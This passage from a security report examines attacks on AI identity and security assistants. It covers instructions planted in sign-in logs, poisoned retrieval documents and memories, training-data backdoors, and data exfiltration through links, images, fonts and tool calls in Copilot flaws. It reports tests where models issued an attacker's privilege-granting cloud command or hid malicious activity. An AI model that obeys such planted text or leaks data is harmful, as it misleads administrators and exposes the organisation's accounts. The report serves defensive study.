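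It is harder to establish which of these fields reach a model. Microsoft says Security Copilot also covers devices, but the product could drop some fields from any record before passing it to the model. A third-party walkthrough, *Top 4 Security Copilot Use Cases and Prompts for Entra*, shows an answer about failed sign-ins that includes each user's display name, the client application and the reason for failure. In the table, "unverified" marks a point that still needs a test or clearer documentation.

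| Field | Who can set it | Length limit | Does a documented assistant read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted user name | Anyone who can reach the login service | At least 120 characters in Windows event 4625; unverified in Entra | Security Copilot reads Entra sign-in logs; this field unverified |
| Domain in Windows event 4625 | Anyone who can attempt a Windows network login | At least 120 characters | Unverified |
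| User agent | Anyone who can send a request | None in the web standard that LevelBlue cites; product limits unverified | Gemini Cloud Assist did in Tenable's test; Security Copilot unverified |
| Device name | Anyone who registers a device, including an attacker with a stolen session | Unverified | Security Copilot reads device records; this field unverified |
| Application display name | Whoever registers the application | Unverified | Security Copilot reads logs that contain it; this field unverified |
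| Guest display name | Usually someone outside the organisation | Unverified | Security Copilot shows users' display names; guests unverified |
| Group description | Delegated administrators; other group owners unverified | Unverified | Security Copilot reads group records; this field unverified |

Only the user agent row is based on an attack against a commercial assistant. The other rows are inferred from documentation or from Neaves's own set-up. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, addresses this gap by testing which attacker-controlled fields survive transfer into a company's log system and then influence the agents that read it. The abstract gives no figures.

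One defence is to clean text before logging it. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, used to log user agents from incoming connections unfiltered. Its developers now sanitise and shorten them, according to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*. This suits a debugging log better than a sign-in log, where an attacker's exact text may be evidence. An identity vendor could keep the full record and shorten only the copy sent to the model.

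### How often planted log text works

Several studies from 2026 measured attack success rates, with results ranging from zero to 100%. Karanjai and colleagues report one of the higher averages, 83.4% across three production models with no added defences. Layered defences reduced the rate to 8.4%. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are adversarial, and the attacks include hiding activity and raising false alarms.

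Whether these attacks work depends largely on what the model has to produce. Pandey and Bhujang gave synthetic logs to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and put attack text in fields such as the user agent or attempted user name. When the model only had to label each entry, blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked, but a false claim to be a security administrator got it to label 68% of malicious entries as benign.

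Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the end of the log and added a verdict that the activity was harmless succeeded 96% of the time without defences, and between 27% and 75% of the time with them. The model left the attacks out or played them down, which is harder to notice than a wrong label, and hardly ever called them benign outright. This is a problem for sign-in logs because summaries are one of the main things administrators ask for.

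The analyst's wording also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, tested an agent that examines computers after a break-in. The attacker already controlled one Windows machine and hid text in the settings of a scheduled task, telling the agent to report no threat. When the analyst asked for an answer in a fixed format, the attack succeeded in at most 12% of 50 trials, depending on the model. With looser requests, it succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials against Qwen3-235B, but never more than 34% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neaves asked for a free-form summary, so his tests probably favoured the attacker. An administrator's casual question in a chat panel probably would too.

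Gemini 4, a newer model, resists crude attempts but can still be fooled by subtler ones. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's logs and had language models decide which security alerts to close. Fixed instructions planted in the logs didn't cause Gemini 4 to close any extra cases. Canale then had another model act as the attacker, rewriting the planted text after seeing each verdict. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 17% of the cases it would otherwise have left open, all on the first attempt. The smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 56% within eight attempts.

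The successful texts in that test were cover stories rather than instructions, such as a claim that another team had authorised the activity, or a ticket number in a justification field. A model that correctly treats every field as data can still rely on false data. The 17% comes from only 24 cases, though, and few outsiders could see the verdict after each attempt.

Canale also found that models make this mistake even when an attacker has planted no text. Models that triaged every alert lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier detection steps had found, depending on the model and set-up. An organisation that tests its assistant only against injection would not detect these losses.

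Planted instructions are more dangerous when the assistant can act on them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models tools for running cloud commands and asked them to investigate and fix problems. One planted log entry described a permission error and recommended attaching a powerful access policy to a role, as if this were official procedure. Doing so would have given a new entitlement to an account the attacker might control. Devstral 2 issued the command in all five trials and cited the log as its justification. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing changed.

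Across 32 planted texts, the rate at which models issued the attacker's exact command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. An instruction not to carry out fixes brought the rate below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued the attacker's command in 30% of trials. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so some of its failures reflect a general tendency to run whatever it reads. Shah calls the results an upper bound for production agents with narrower tools. For example, Okta's Managed MCP Server offers specific functions such as suspending a user, and planted text could only make a model misuse those functions.

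### Disabling the wrong account

In Microsoft's examples, an analyst uses Security Copilot to investigate a suspicious account. Suppose an attacker is guessing the password of Karita, the employee in those examples, and adds text to the user agent of every attempt. The attacker claims in this text that Karita's failed sign-ins come from a scheduled test and that the real target is Daniel, a colleague in payroll. The attacker uses the user agent rather than the user name because each guess at Karita's password has to include her real user name.

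An analyst notices the failures and asks the assistant which account is under attack. The assistant attributes them to a problem with Daniel's account and recommends disabling it, so the analyst disables it. Daniel can no longer work, the attacker keeps guessing Karita's password, and the security team thinks it has dealt with the incident.

This example is an inference from two tests, neither of which involved an IAM product. Neaves's web server test supports the first half, since text in a user agent changed how the model reported another field in the same record. Nakajima's test supports the second half, since text in one scheduled task made an agent accuse a different, legitimate task and invent reasons for the accusation. The attack would fail if the assistant never passed the user agent to the model, or if the model ignored the text, as Gemini 4 usually did in Canale's tests.

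The analyst could also catch the mistake by opening the sign-in records, which would still show Karita's name. Evidence the attacker can't tamper with also helps. When Canale tested a complete detection system, the attacker got Gemini 4 to close two alerts, but no attack went undetected, because each had set off another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach. These checks work only if someone makes them before acting, and an assistant with permission to suspend users could lock Daniel out before the analyst had opened any records.

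## Poisoned documents, memories and access histories

An identity assistant may retrieve procedure documents, follow guidance that an administrator uploaded, remember facts from earlier conversations, or base a recommendation on past decisions. A single change to any of these sources can affect every later answer that draws on it, which can mean answers to many people over months. Text planted in a sign-in log matters only when someone asks about that sign-in.

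The stores differ mainly in who can write to them. Many employees can edit files on a shared drive, while Microsoft lets only senior administrators upload guidance. An assistant may save a memory after reading a stranger's web page. A decision history records approvers' decisions, whether or not they were paying attention.

### Documents the assistant retrieves

Suppose an employee asks a help-desk assistant, "Who can approve access to the payroll application?" A RAG product typically turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The product ranks the stored texts by their similarity to the question and puts the top *k*, perhaps five or ten, into the model's input.

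*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted text has to meet. Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer the attacker wants, *p* the planted text and *D* the store before the attack.

- **Retrieval:** *p* ∈ Topₖ(*q*, *D* ∪ {*p*}). The planted text is among the *k* texts most similar to the question.
- **Generation:** LLM(*q*, *p*) = *a*. The model gives the attacker's answer when *p* is the only text it reads alongside the question.

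A text that steers the model by itself is also more likely to steer it when other texts are present, though this isn't guaranteed.

It's hard to meet both conditions with one piece of writing. A copy of the question is the closest match to it but contains no false answer, while a persuasive false passage might rank too low for the product to retrieve it. Zou and colleagues therefore joined the two as *p* = *q* ‖ *f*, where *q* is the question and *f* is a false passage written by a language model.

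The researchers added five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 target questions. Texts containing only the question succeeded just 3% of the time, even though the system always retrieved them. Texts containing only the false passage succeeded 69% of the time, although the system retrieved only about half of them. The attacker had to guess what people would ask, but only roughly, since the attack still succeeded 87% of the time when the researchers reworded the questions.

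The 97% comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model read almost nothing else. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. It proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text, in which the attacker acknowledges that other sources give a different answer and claims they are out of date. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports that the two variants of CorruptRAG had attack success rates of 95% and 97% in the original tests.

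Both attacks targeted research systems. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from their company's own files. In their main example, an employee tries to mislead a sales director by saving a false sales report next to the genuine one. This failed at first because Copilot presented both sets of figures with links to both reports, and the director would probably have asked why they disagreed.

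The attack worked after the employee added a sentence claiming that the false report took precedence over all other documents. Copilot then left out the genuine report. Another sentence asking for the source to remain private made Copilot drop the link to the false report. When the employee marked the false report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, although the genuine report was still available. The added sentences are indirect prompt injections, so ConfusedPilot combined false data with instructions, whereas PoisonedRAG used false data alone.

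*ConfusedPilot* reports delays rather than success rates. With one false document among 100 genuine ones on the topic, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 50 among 500, it changed after 406 seconds. Copilot also continued to use a false report for about 42 seconds after its author had deleted it. In that time, an employee might save the false answer in a new document, which Copilot could later retrieve. The tests are evidence of how such an assistant can fail, but Copilot may behave differently now because Microsoft has had two years to change it.

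Korn's tests from May 2026 are more informative about current systems. He asked 921 questions that could be answered from the store and planted one false text for each. All the systems used GPT-5-mini but read the store differently. The standard system retrieved ten texts once. An agentic system could search repeatedly and open individual documents. A recursive system wrote code to sift through about 2,600 passages, and a debate system gave each of ten texts to a separate copy of the model and had the copies argue.

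| System | CorruptRAG text | Plain false text | Plain false text, when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9% | 30.7% | 49.3% |
| Agentic | 43.8% | 9.4% | 14.9% |
| Recursive | 24.4% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Debate | 45.5% | 28.0% | 44.7% |

These attack success rates cover only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack. The debate system's results are hard to interpret because it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. The recursive system may have done best because it reasoned better about the contradiction or just because it read so many genuine passages, and Korn can't tell which.

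The plain false text is a useful comparison because it resembles an ordinary mistake, such as a procedure that someone forgot to update. It fooled the standard system on almost half of the questions for which the system retrieved it. CorruptRAG's claim that other sources are outdated accounted for much of the rest of the attack's success. This is a problem for identity teams because their genuine documents often contain the same claim. An attacker could forge a procedure which notes that older pages name the finance director as the approver for payroll access but that team leaders took over in June, and it would look like any other update.

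Results also vary a lot between models and collections. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. Seven succeeded against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. In a separate test, an attack that required the system to retrieve planted texts together worked 38% of the time when the system ranked texts by embeddings alone. It never worked when the system used hybrid retrieval, which also matches exact words. Hybrid retrieval might be less effective against a text that begins with the user's question, since that text also contains the question's exact words.

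Attack success rates can also make a defence look better than it is. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before. If a defence causes the help-desk assistant to name the wrong approver, the request goes to the wrong person, just as it would if an attacker had caused the error.

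None of these tests involved an IAM product. The closest match would be a help-desk assistant that retrieves procedures from a shared drive. On-behalf-of access would not protect it, because the attacker has shared the planted file with the employee.

### Guidance from administrators

Administrators can guide Microsoft's Conditional Access agent through custom instructions or an uploaded file. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent knowledge base*, each tenant can have one such file, in Word or PDF format. The agent extracts the relevant guidance, summarises it, and applies the approved summary to future recommendations. The file can set naming rules, specify which policies apply to contractors or administrators, list the policies the organisation wants, and designate break-glass accounts.

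An attacker's sentence in this file only has to be included in the summary to reach the model's input, without being selected from among millions of others. The difficulty is getting it into the file, because uploading a file requires at least the Security Administrator role.

Validating the group names in custom instructions doesn't cover who belongs to each group. If an instruction excludes the break-glass group, anyone who can add members to that group can influence the agent's recommendations without editing the instruction. Microsoft also suggests creating a dynamic group that automatically contains every guest and instructing the agent not to consider it. This avoids unwanted suggestions, but the agent would no longer point out a guest whom no policy covers.

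The uploaded file is probably easier to tamper with because people may work on it for weeks before anyone uploads it. Suppose an identity team keeps its standards in a Word document on a shared drive, and the document lists two break-glass accounts. A contractor with editing rights adds a third, which is an ordinary account with a similar name and a password the contractor knows. This example is an inference from Microsoft's documentation, as nobody appears to have published an attack on this feature. The extra account would have to pass the following checks.

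1. **The upload.** The contractor can't upload the file and has to wait for a Security Administrator to do so. The administrator could catch the change by comparing the new version with the last one.

2. **The file check.** The file has to be a Word or PDF document of no more than 5 MB, and a sensitivity label may block it. The agent also checks that the file contains the necessary information. One more line in a list would not break any of these rules.

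3. **The summary.** The administrator could notice that the agent's summary mentions three break-glass accounts when there should be two. This works only if the summary names them and the administrator remembers how many there are. Microsoft refers to an "approved understanding" but doesn't specify who approves it.

4. **The account name.** Microsoft doesn't describe the same validation for names in the file as for names in custom instructions. It would make no difference here, because the contractor's account exists.

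5. **The recommendation.** On its next run, the agent could include the account in the exclusions of any new policy it suggests. It could also report the account as missing from the exclusions of existing policies and recommend adding it. Depending on the settings, an administrator approves a new policy before the agent creates it or reviews it afterwards in report-only mode. The organisation can also send suggestions to ServiceNow, a system for managing change requests, where someone else approves them.

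Even a conscientious reviewer could miss the change at the last check. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar account among the exclusions would naturally look it up in the organisation's standards, and the altered document would confirm that it belongs there. To catch the change, the reviewer needs a list of break-glass accounts that the contractor can't edit, perhaps one the security team keeps separately. Even if every check fails, the contractor gains only an account that can sign in with just a password, and the harm it can do depends on its existing entitlements.

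The file could also contain an instruction more drastic than an exclusion. One of Microsoft's sample sentences would have the agent create a policy and enable it. The agent's own permissions let it create policies only in report-only mode, so it may well be unable to comply without an administrator's help.

### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants now save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, keeps a list of saved memories that the user can view and delete. An attacker who adds a false fact to such a list doesn't need to be present when the assistant uses it.

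Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. In 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had studied 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The links were typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate such links, so a marketing department can make them without technical skill.

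All the companies were legitimate businesses. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours in Copilot no longer occurred. One of the companies was a security vendor that wanted assistants to treat it as an authority in its field. An administrator who clicked the vendor's link might ask for advice on access controls weeks later and receive the vendor's marketing, with no reason to connect the answer to the link.

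Those prompts depended on a user's click. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid their instructions in documents that a user asks the assistant to read. The attacker in their tests could not see the memory store or take part in the later conversation. An attack of this kind has three stages, and its overall success rate is roughly the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | written) × P(use | retrieved)

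For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately for six models. When the models managed their own memory, the rate at which they saved false memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files, ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. The rate was lower for every model when a separate program decided what to save.

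When the user's later request was related to the memory, the system retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time, and the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. With a separate memory program, the product of the three rates is about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60) and about 35% for GPT-5.5 (0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79). Measured end-to-end rates ranged from 3% to 66% on related agent tasks. They never exceeded 5% on unrelated tasks, so an attacker has to predict what the user will ask about. This isn't difficult for an identity team, because its members ask about the same few subjects every week.

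Despite its low write rate, Claude acted on a false memory in 60% of related agent tasks once the memory was in place. The researchers also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't give a success rate for new attacks.

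The study also shows that a company that tested its assistant with an older, simpler method would wrongly conclude that it was nearly safe. That method, which hides the instruction in a fake user review, got GPT-5.4 to save only 3% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, while the method that Pulipaka and colleagues had refined automatically got it to save 97%.

Defences had a similar weakness. One automatically improved system prompt reduced Kimi-K2.6's write rate to 6.2% for memories about preferences and beliefs, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack was adapted to that prompt. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning.

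Researchers have only recently begun to test attacks that assume realistic access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises much of the earlier work for assuming that the attacker can write to the memory store or use the victim's assistant directly. One earlier attack did work through web pages, but the agent had to save the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would have stopped it. A more realistic attacker would plant text in the data that an agent's tools return. For an identity assistant, this would include the sign-in logs and directory records that outsiders can partly write.

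Suppose an assistant with persistent memory reads a supplier's onboarding document for an administrator and saves the claim that the supplier's staff have already passed the company's identity checks. Months later, the administrator asks whether a new contractor from that supplier needs further verification before receiving an account, and the assistant says no. This scenario is an inference, since none of the memory tests used an IAM product. The error would be awkward to investigate because the log of the second conversation would not contain the document. Deleting the document wouldn't correct the error either, because a saved memory remains until someone finds and removes it. In the *ConfusedPilot* tests, by contrast, a deleted file stopped appearing in Copilot's answers within minutes.

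### Past decisions

An access review records who kept which entitlement, and a product can use that record to recommend decisions for the next review. Microsoft's Access Review Agent did this in a public preview. Microsoft announced that it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026 and would not make the agent a regular product. The design is still relevant because Microsoft intends to use what it learned in Entra's ordinary access reviews.

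The agent didn't let a language model decide. A deterministic scoring mechanism, meaning fixed rules that always give the same result for the same data, recommended approval or denial. The language model then wrote a justification and answered the reviewer's questions in Microsoft Teams, and the reviewer made the final decision. The score took seven signals into account:

- whether the user had signed in
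- whether the user had a low affiliation with the other people who held the access
- whether the account was enabled
- whether the person's employment had ended
- whether the person had changed jobs within the company in the past 30 days, according to an automated workflow
- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds of a recurring review
- the history of requests and approvals, for access packages (bundles of entitlements that people request together)

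Code calculated the score, so instructions written in a display name or a justification could not change it. An attacker might still have manipulated the explanation if such text reached the language model, but Microsoft's description doesn't establish that it did. The score still depended on the data, and several of the signals reflect what other people had approved before.

Microsoft hasn't published the weights, so the following rule is invented to show the mechanism. An account gets one point if its owner has signed in recently, one if at least half of the other people with the entitlement work in the owner's department, and one if a reviewer approved the entitlement last time. An account with two or more points gets a recommendation to approve.

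Mira works in marketing and has an auditor role she doesn't need in the payroll application. Ten other people have the role, two of them in marketing. She has signed in recently but has never been through a review, so she gets one point and the rule recommends denial. Suppose busy managers had approved the role for eight more people in marketing before the review, without checking why they wanted it.

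| Situation | Signed in | Other holders in marketing | Approved last time | Points | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the careless approvals | Yes (1) | 2 of 10, 20% (0) | No (0) | 1 | Deny |
| After eight careless approvals | Yes (1) | 10 of 18, 56% (1) | No (0) | 2 | Approve |
| Next review, after a partial clean-up | Yes (1) | 4 of 12, 33% (0) | Yes (1) | 2 | Approve |

The eight approvals change the recommendation for Mira, although nothing about her has changed. If the reviewer follows that recommendation, the mistake becomes hard to undo. In the last row, the company has since removed the role from six people in marketing. Mira's colleagues no longer count in her favour, but her own earlier approval does.

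This example involves no attack, and the language model could explain each recommendation accurately. The explanation might be that most other holders of the role work in Mira's department, which is true, but a reviewer could easily take this as evidence that the department needs the role. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, when participants disagreed with a model about whether to allow or deny access, they preferred the model's decision in about half of the cases after reading its explanation.

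An attacker could deliberately produce the same shift by encouraging colleagues to request a role from an approver who rarely says no. This would take patience, and each request would leave a record. The accidental version is probably a greater risk to organisations. One remedy is to count an earlier decision only if the reviewer gave a specific reason for it. A simpler one is to show reviewers which points came from other people's approvals, so they can disregard those points.

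### Training data

A vendor could also train a model on past access decisions instead of using fixed rules. Careless approvals would then become training examples, and it would be harder to tell which ones had affected a recommendation. Files uploaded to the Conditional Access agent don't carry this risk, because Microsoft says it doesn't use them to train models.

Attackers can also poison training data to create a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded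 random text. About 250 such documents were enough to install the backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This challenges the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after the trigger. An attacker who put the trigger in a user name or another field that an identity assistant reads could spoil its summary, which would be a nuisance during an investigation but wouldn't give anyone access. The researchers left open whether the same number of documents would work for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. A backdoor that made the model recommend approval whenever an access request contained a certain phrase would be more complicated, because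 the model would have to remain fluent and give a plausible reason.

An attacker who wanted that result would probably do better to target a small model that a company trains on its own approval records. These records are a far smaller dataset than a general model's training data, and employees write part of them when they explain why they need access. An employee could repeat an unusual phrase in dozens of harmless requests that approvers are sure to grant, then use it in a request they would normally refuse. This is an inference that no published work has tested, and the attack would fail if the company left the free-text justifications out of the training data.

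## How identity data leaks through the assistant's output

An attacker with a list of administrators knows whom to phish. If an account has no multifactor authentication, a stolen password is enough to sign in. Policy exclusions show which accounts are exempt from the normal sign-in rules, and nobody is likely to notice a stranger using a dormant account. This information is usually spread across separate reports, but an identity assistant can combine it, so a single question might produce a list of dormant administrator accounts that no multifactor policy covers.

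Identity data can leak when an injected instruction makes the assistant send it out, or when the assistant shows an employee more than they should see. It can also leak from a model trained on it or a search index built from it.

### Links, images and tool calls

A model produces only text, so something else has to carry stolen data out of the organisation. Attackers usually put the data in a web address. When a browser requests a page or picture, the server receives the full address and can log it. If the address ends with three administrators' names, an attacker who runs the server can read them in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

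Microsoft (2025) describes several ways to trigger such a request. An injected instruction can make the assistant display a link, which works only if the user clicks it, or an image, which the browser loads without a click. An assistant with tools can send the data itself, for example by writing to a public code repository. An attacker who can see whether a tool call happened can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from that alone.

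A link can also carry data the user can't see. In an earlier attack on Copilot, described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used invisible characters to hide sales figures and multifactor codes in a link. Google's fix for Gemini Cloud Assist, which prints the full address, would show a user where such a link leads but might not reveal the hidden data.

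Vendors can remove external links from answers and use a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load images and other content. But removing links doesn't stop data from leaking through tool calls, and an attacker may be able to collect data through a site on the list. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes several such cases. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in an address. Instructions in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form.

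A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which Noma's researchers reported in 2025, is closer to the problem with sign-in logs. The attacker typed instructions into a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the assistant about the enquiry, it put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce's list of allowed domains still included one whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data.

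Even a tool that can't send free text may leak identity data. Anthropic stopped Claude's web tool from opening addresses the model had made up, but the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site had a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the answers by following them. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

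This is slow for stealing emails, but identity data can be very compact. Each visit to one of 26 links conveys log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 employees whose names the attacker already has takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so three visits would be enough to reveal which employee's account lacks multifactor authentication.

### Three leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have demonstrated complete attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general enterprise assistant that reads employees' emails, files and chats.

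The first, EchoLeak, needed one email from an outsider. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls it a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. To make retrieval likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on subjects such as employee onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section.

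The attack then had to get past several defences. Microsoft's injection filter missed the email because the instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed ordinary external links but not those written in a less common notation. The same notation worked for images, which load without a click, but the content security policy blocked images from the attacker's server. The researchers first got around this through SharePoint, but the victim had to accept an invitation. They then found an allowed Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, without an invitation.

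EchoLeak could expose anything in the model's input, including the chat history and files Copilot had retrieved. The attack email also included an instruction not to mention it as a source. Ravia says that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Restricting which files Copilot could read would still have reduced what it could leak.

The SearchLeak attack began with a crafted link. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Copilot's enterprise search page accepted a search phrase as part of its web address and treated the phrase as instructions. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and a victim who clicked it would submit the prompt under their own account. Security tools that check links treated the address as trusted because it belonged to Microsoft. Varonis had already used the technique against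 the consumer version of Copilot, as *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes.

A crafted link has features of both direct and indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes the text but the product receives it as the user's own request. A defence that marks retrieved documents as untrusted would probably miss the prompt, because it arrives through the link rather than in a document.

The last steps of the attack used two ordinary web flaws. Copilot neutralized dangerous formatting only after finishing its answer, but the browser loaded an image while the answer was still appearing. The image request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's server then fetched the attacker's URL. Varonis's example leaked the subject line of an email that contained a security code. An attacker who stole such a code in time could sign in with it, so a leak from a general assistant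 can become an identity problem even when no IAM product is involved.

Rehberger found the third flaw, CVE-2026-24299, and explains it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In his demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot find a particular email and create a small web page that loaded a font from Rehberger's server, with the email's contents in the font's URL. Copilot removed image tags from such pages, but the rules for fonts were looser, a gap Rehberger found with Copilot's help.

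By default, Copilot showed the page's code instead of displaying the page. This would have stopped the leak, so Rehberger added an instruction to open the preview. The attack worked in Excel and in the desktop and web versions of Word. He also found that the content security policy varied with the application hosting Copilot, so test results from one application might not apply to another.

In another variant, a document planted a memory that made Copilot leak passwords and codes the user pasted into later conversations. Rehberger cites Microsoft documentation from April 2026 stating that the audit log does not record memory changes. An investigator would therefore have trouble determining when the leak began.

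The table combines the researchers' accounts with Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) for SearchLeak and the public vulnerability records in GCVE (2025) and GCVE (2026) for the other two. CVSS is a standard severity score from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | What the victim had to do | What could leak | Microsoft's CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Anything in Copilot's input | 9.3 | Fixed by June 2025 |
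| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Click one link | Emails, calendar entries and files the user could access | 6.5 | Fixed by 4 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Use Copilot with a malicious document | Emails, Teams messages and other data the user could access | 5.3 | Main leak fixed on 5 March 2026; memory variant in December 2025 |

No public evidence shows that criminals used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or CVE-2026-24299. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Microsoft says the same about SearchLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists Microsoft's exploitation status for that vulnerability as "Not Exploited". Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, but outsiders can't check its logs.

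The scores are a poor guide to how much an attacker could steal, because all three flaws received the highest rating for loss of confidentiality. SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299 scored lower than EchoLeak partly because the victim had to do something specific, and CVE-2026-24299 lost further points because Microsoft considered the attack complex. Microsoft still rated both critical on its own severity scale. EchoLeak's score is also debatable, since the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

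### What identity assistants have in common with Copilot

Rehberger uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions behind these leaks: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Identity assistants meet the first condition. Many also meet the second, because they read sign-in logs or directory records that outsiders can partly write.

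The third condition depends on the product. Gemini Cloud Assist met it by displaying clickable links. Security Copilot has plugins that fetch web pages, which could send data out if an injected instruction could choose the address. This is an inference from Microsoft's documentation, and restrictions on the plugins might prevent such a leak.

Okta's Managed MCP Server is harder to assess because the customer's own program displays the answers, and that program may or may not load external images. Two customers with identical Okta settings could therefore face different risks. The risk also depends on which other tools are connected to the program. If one of them can send email, an injected instruction could make the program retrieve a list of administrators through Okta and email it out, without exploiting a flaw in Okta's server or the email tool.

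An identity team can test for these channels with harmless data. It could ask the assistant to display an image from a server the team controls, then check whether the server receives a request. The team should test links, fonts and tools as well as images, in every application where the assistant appears. It should also check whether the assistant accepts a prompt included in its own web address.

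### Answers that reveal too much

An assistant can leak identity data to an employee who asks an honest question, most easily when it searches with its own permissions rather than the employee's. Suppose a company builds a help-desk assistant on a service account that can read the whole directory. An employee asks who can reset passwords for the payroll team, and the assistant lists the administrators, including one whose account is exempt from multifactor authentication. The same authorisation gap exposed strangers' card details in Tenable's test.

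On-behalf-of access prevents this only if the user's permissions are sensible. Suppose an identity team working on a clean-up project exports a list of accounts without multifactor authentication, saves it on SharePoint and accidentally shares it with the whole company. Few employees would come across the file by browsing. But if someone asks an assistant why they have to use a phone code when a colleague doesn't, it might retrieve the list and name the other accounts on it. The assistant would still be following the access rules, because the employee had permission to open the file.

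Sharing a file too widely also makes an injection attack worse, because the file is exposed through every employee who uses the assistant. With SearchLeak, the attacker could have sent the link to any of them.

Microsoft recommends sensitivity labels, which classify files and can restrict what Copilot may use. Administrators can also use a data-loss policy to stop Copilot from summarising labelled files. These controls don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but someone has to label the file first. A temporary export may go unlabelled because people forget about it or because its name doesn't show how sensitive its contents are. A company could instead check the user's permissions before retrieval, but that wouldn't help with the SharePoint file until someone corrected its sharing settings.

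Leaks are harder to prevent when the assistant combines information. A helpdesk employee may have good reason to look up individual people's sign-in methods, but a table of everyone without multifactor authentication combines many legitimate lookups into a list of targets. Compiling the same list by hand would take longer and leave a more suspicious pattern in the logs. An organisation could allow individual lookups but require a more senior role for bulk results.

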